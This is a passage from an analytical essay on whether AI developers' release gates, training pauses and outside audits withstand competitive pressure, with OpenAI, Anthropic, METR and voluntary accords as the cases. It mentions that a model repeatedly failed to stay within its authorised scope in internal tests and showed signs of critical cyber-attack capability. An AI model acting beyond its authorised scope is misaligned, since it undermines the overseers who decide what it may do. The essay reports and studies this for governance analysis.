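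The pauses show that people at OpenAI could still stop the work and were willing to accept some setbacks. The company said in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the training pauses mostly followed security incidents, and Wiener's factory owner could also stop his machine once he knew what it had done. The pauses are therefore better evidence that OpenAI can react to problems than that its gates catch them beforehand.

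OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that release gates can hold under competition. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release because the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company did so although customers were waiting and a rival had launched a new model six days earlier. One refusal doesn't show how often a worse model gets through, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close the decision was.

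### Where the computing power went

Stopping one model need not slow a company down much. On 7 August OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber attacks, and restricted work on it. Over the next week, the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent, but the amount for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

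Those figures are enough to work out the overall effect. If Astra models had been using *A* and the others *B*, then

0.172*B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9*A*

Astra models had therefore been using about a quarter of the total. Their use fell by 0.592*A*, but researchers had largely moved to other models, so only 15 per cent of that fall, or about 2 per cent of the total, was not replaced.

To its credit, OpenAI published these figures itself and drew much the same conclusion. The other models may have been safer to work on, so the shift wasn't necessarily a way round the restriction. But because of the shift, a pause on a single model is weak evidence of whether the company would accept a slower pace overall. The July shutdown was a harder test, because it closed a service that training relied on, and OpenAI's computing use for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

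### Anthropic drops a promise, then pauses anyway

In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the competition argument predicts, since the decision to pause now depends on what rivals are doing as well as on how dangerous the model is.

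Anthropic argues that pausing alone would only change which company leads, The Next Web reported in June. It wants a way for several developers in several countries to slow down together and verify that the others have done so. This position is reasonable if Anthropic's rivals are less careful, but every developer can say that about the others, and outsiders have trouble telling which is right.

In August, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause because its safeguards were working, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI announced a pause days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this split might put the two companies on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

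Then Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says that Anthropic made the decision independently of any security incident. If so, the pause was less reactive than OpenAI's, even though Anthropic had given up its promise to pause. The policy was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do. But since February, its customers and critics have had no written commitment to point to if it decides not to pause next time.

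Neither company's pauses prove that it was willing to lose money for safety. A company that is about to sell shares has good reason to avoid another serious incident. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A company with such a shortage may lose less by postponing its next model. Stronger evidence against the competition argument would be a developer with spare computing power refusing a profitable release while a rival was pulling ahead.

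### Asking rivals to follow the same rule

Both companies now say they want rules that bind their competitors too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a coordinated pause at a staff meeting in September, though Siddiqui warned that rivals might be hard to persuade. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The company said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. The two lenders deciding whether to keep reviewing refusals are in the same position.

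Under the proposal, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether a developer could reliably monitor its model's behaviour. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces that actually came next, then

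perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Better predictors have lower perplexity. A model that gave each correct piece a probability of 25 per cent would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

A perplexity limit is a proxy objective, and like other proxies it can be met while the real goal is missed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its model became much more capable. OpenAI's published scores also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

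The proposal doesn't explain who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Without enforcement, developers would have the same reason to cheat as the two lenders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published proposals for legislation a few hours earlier.

### Outside checks

Outsiders have already improved at least one company's evidence. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

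In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, so the company had apparently corrected the presentation. METR still wanted larger surveys and earlier warning signs. It could ask for these and publish its opinion, but it had no power to hold back a model's release.

Amodei proposed going further in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see failed tests and internal objections that never reach a published report. Access to these would have helped in the Robodebt case. But the evaluators could stop a release only if the company had agreed in advance not to proceed without their approval, and a company that agreed to this voluntarily could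 also end the agreement.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, has the same limitation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Of these, the board committee is the most likely to have the power to refuse a release, and it is part of the company. The auditor can report what it finds. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that ignored its auditor would mainly risk embarrassment.

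Illinois has made auditing a legal duty with SB 315. A developer can't abandon a legal duty as easily as Anthropic abandoned its promise, and a duty that applies to every large developer doesn't put the most careful one at a disadvantage. But an audit produces a report, and it becomes an approval gate only if the law forbids a release until the auditor has signed off, or lets a regulator block the release because of the auditor's findings. An auditor with that power would come under pressure to hurry, as JPMorgan's model reviewers apparently did, and more so if the developer chose and paid the auditor.
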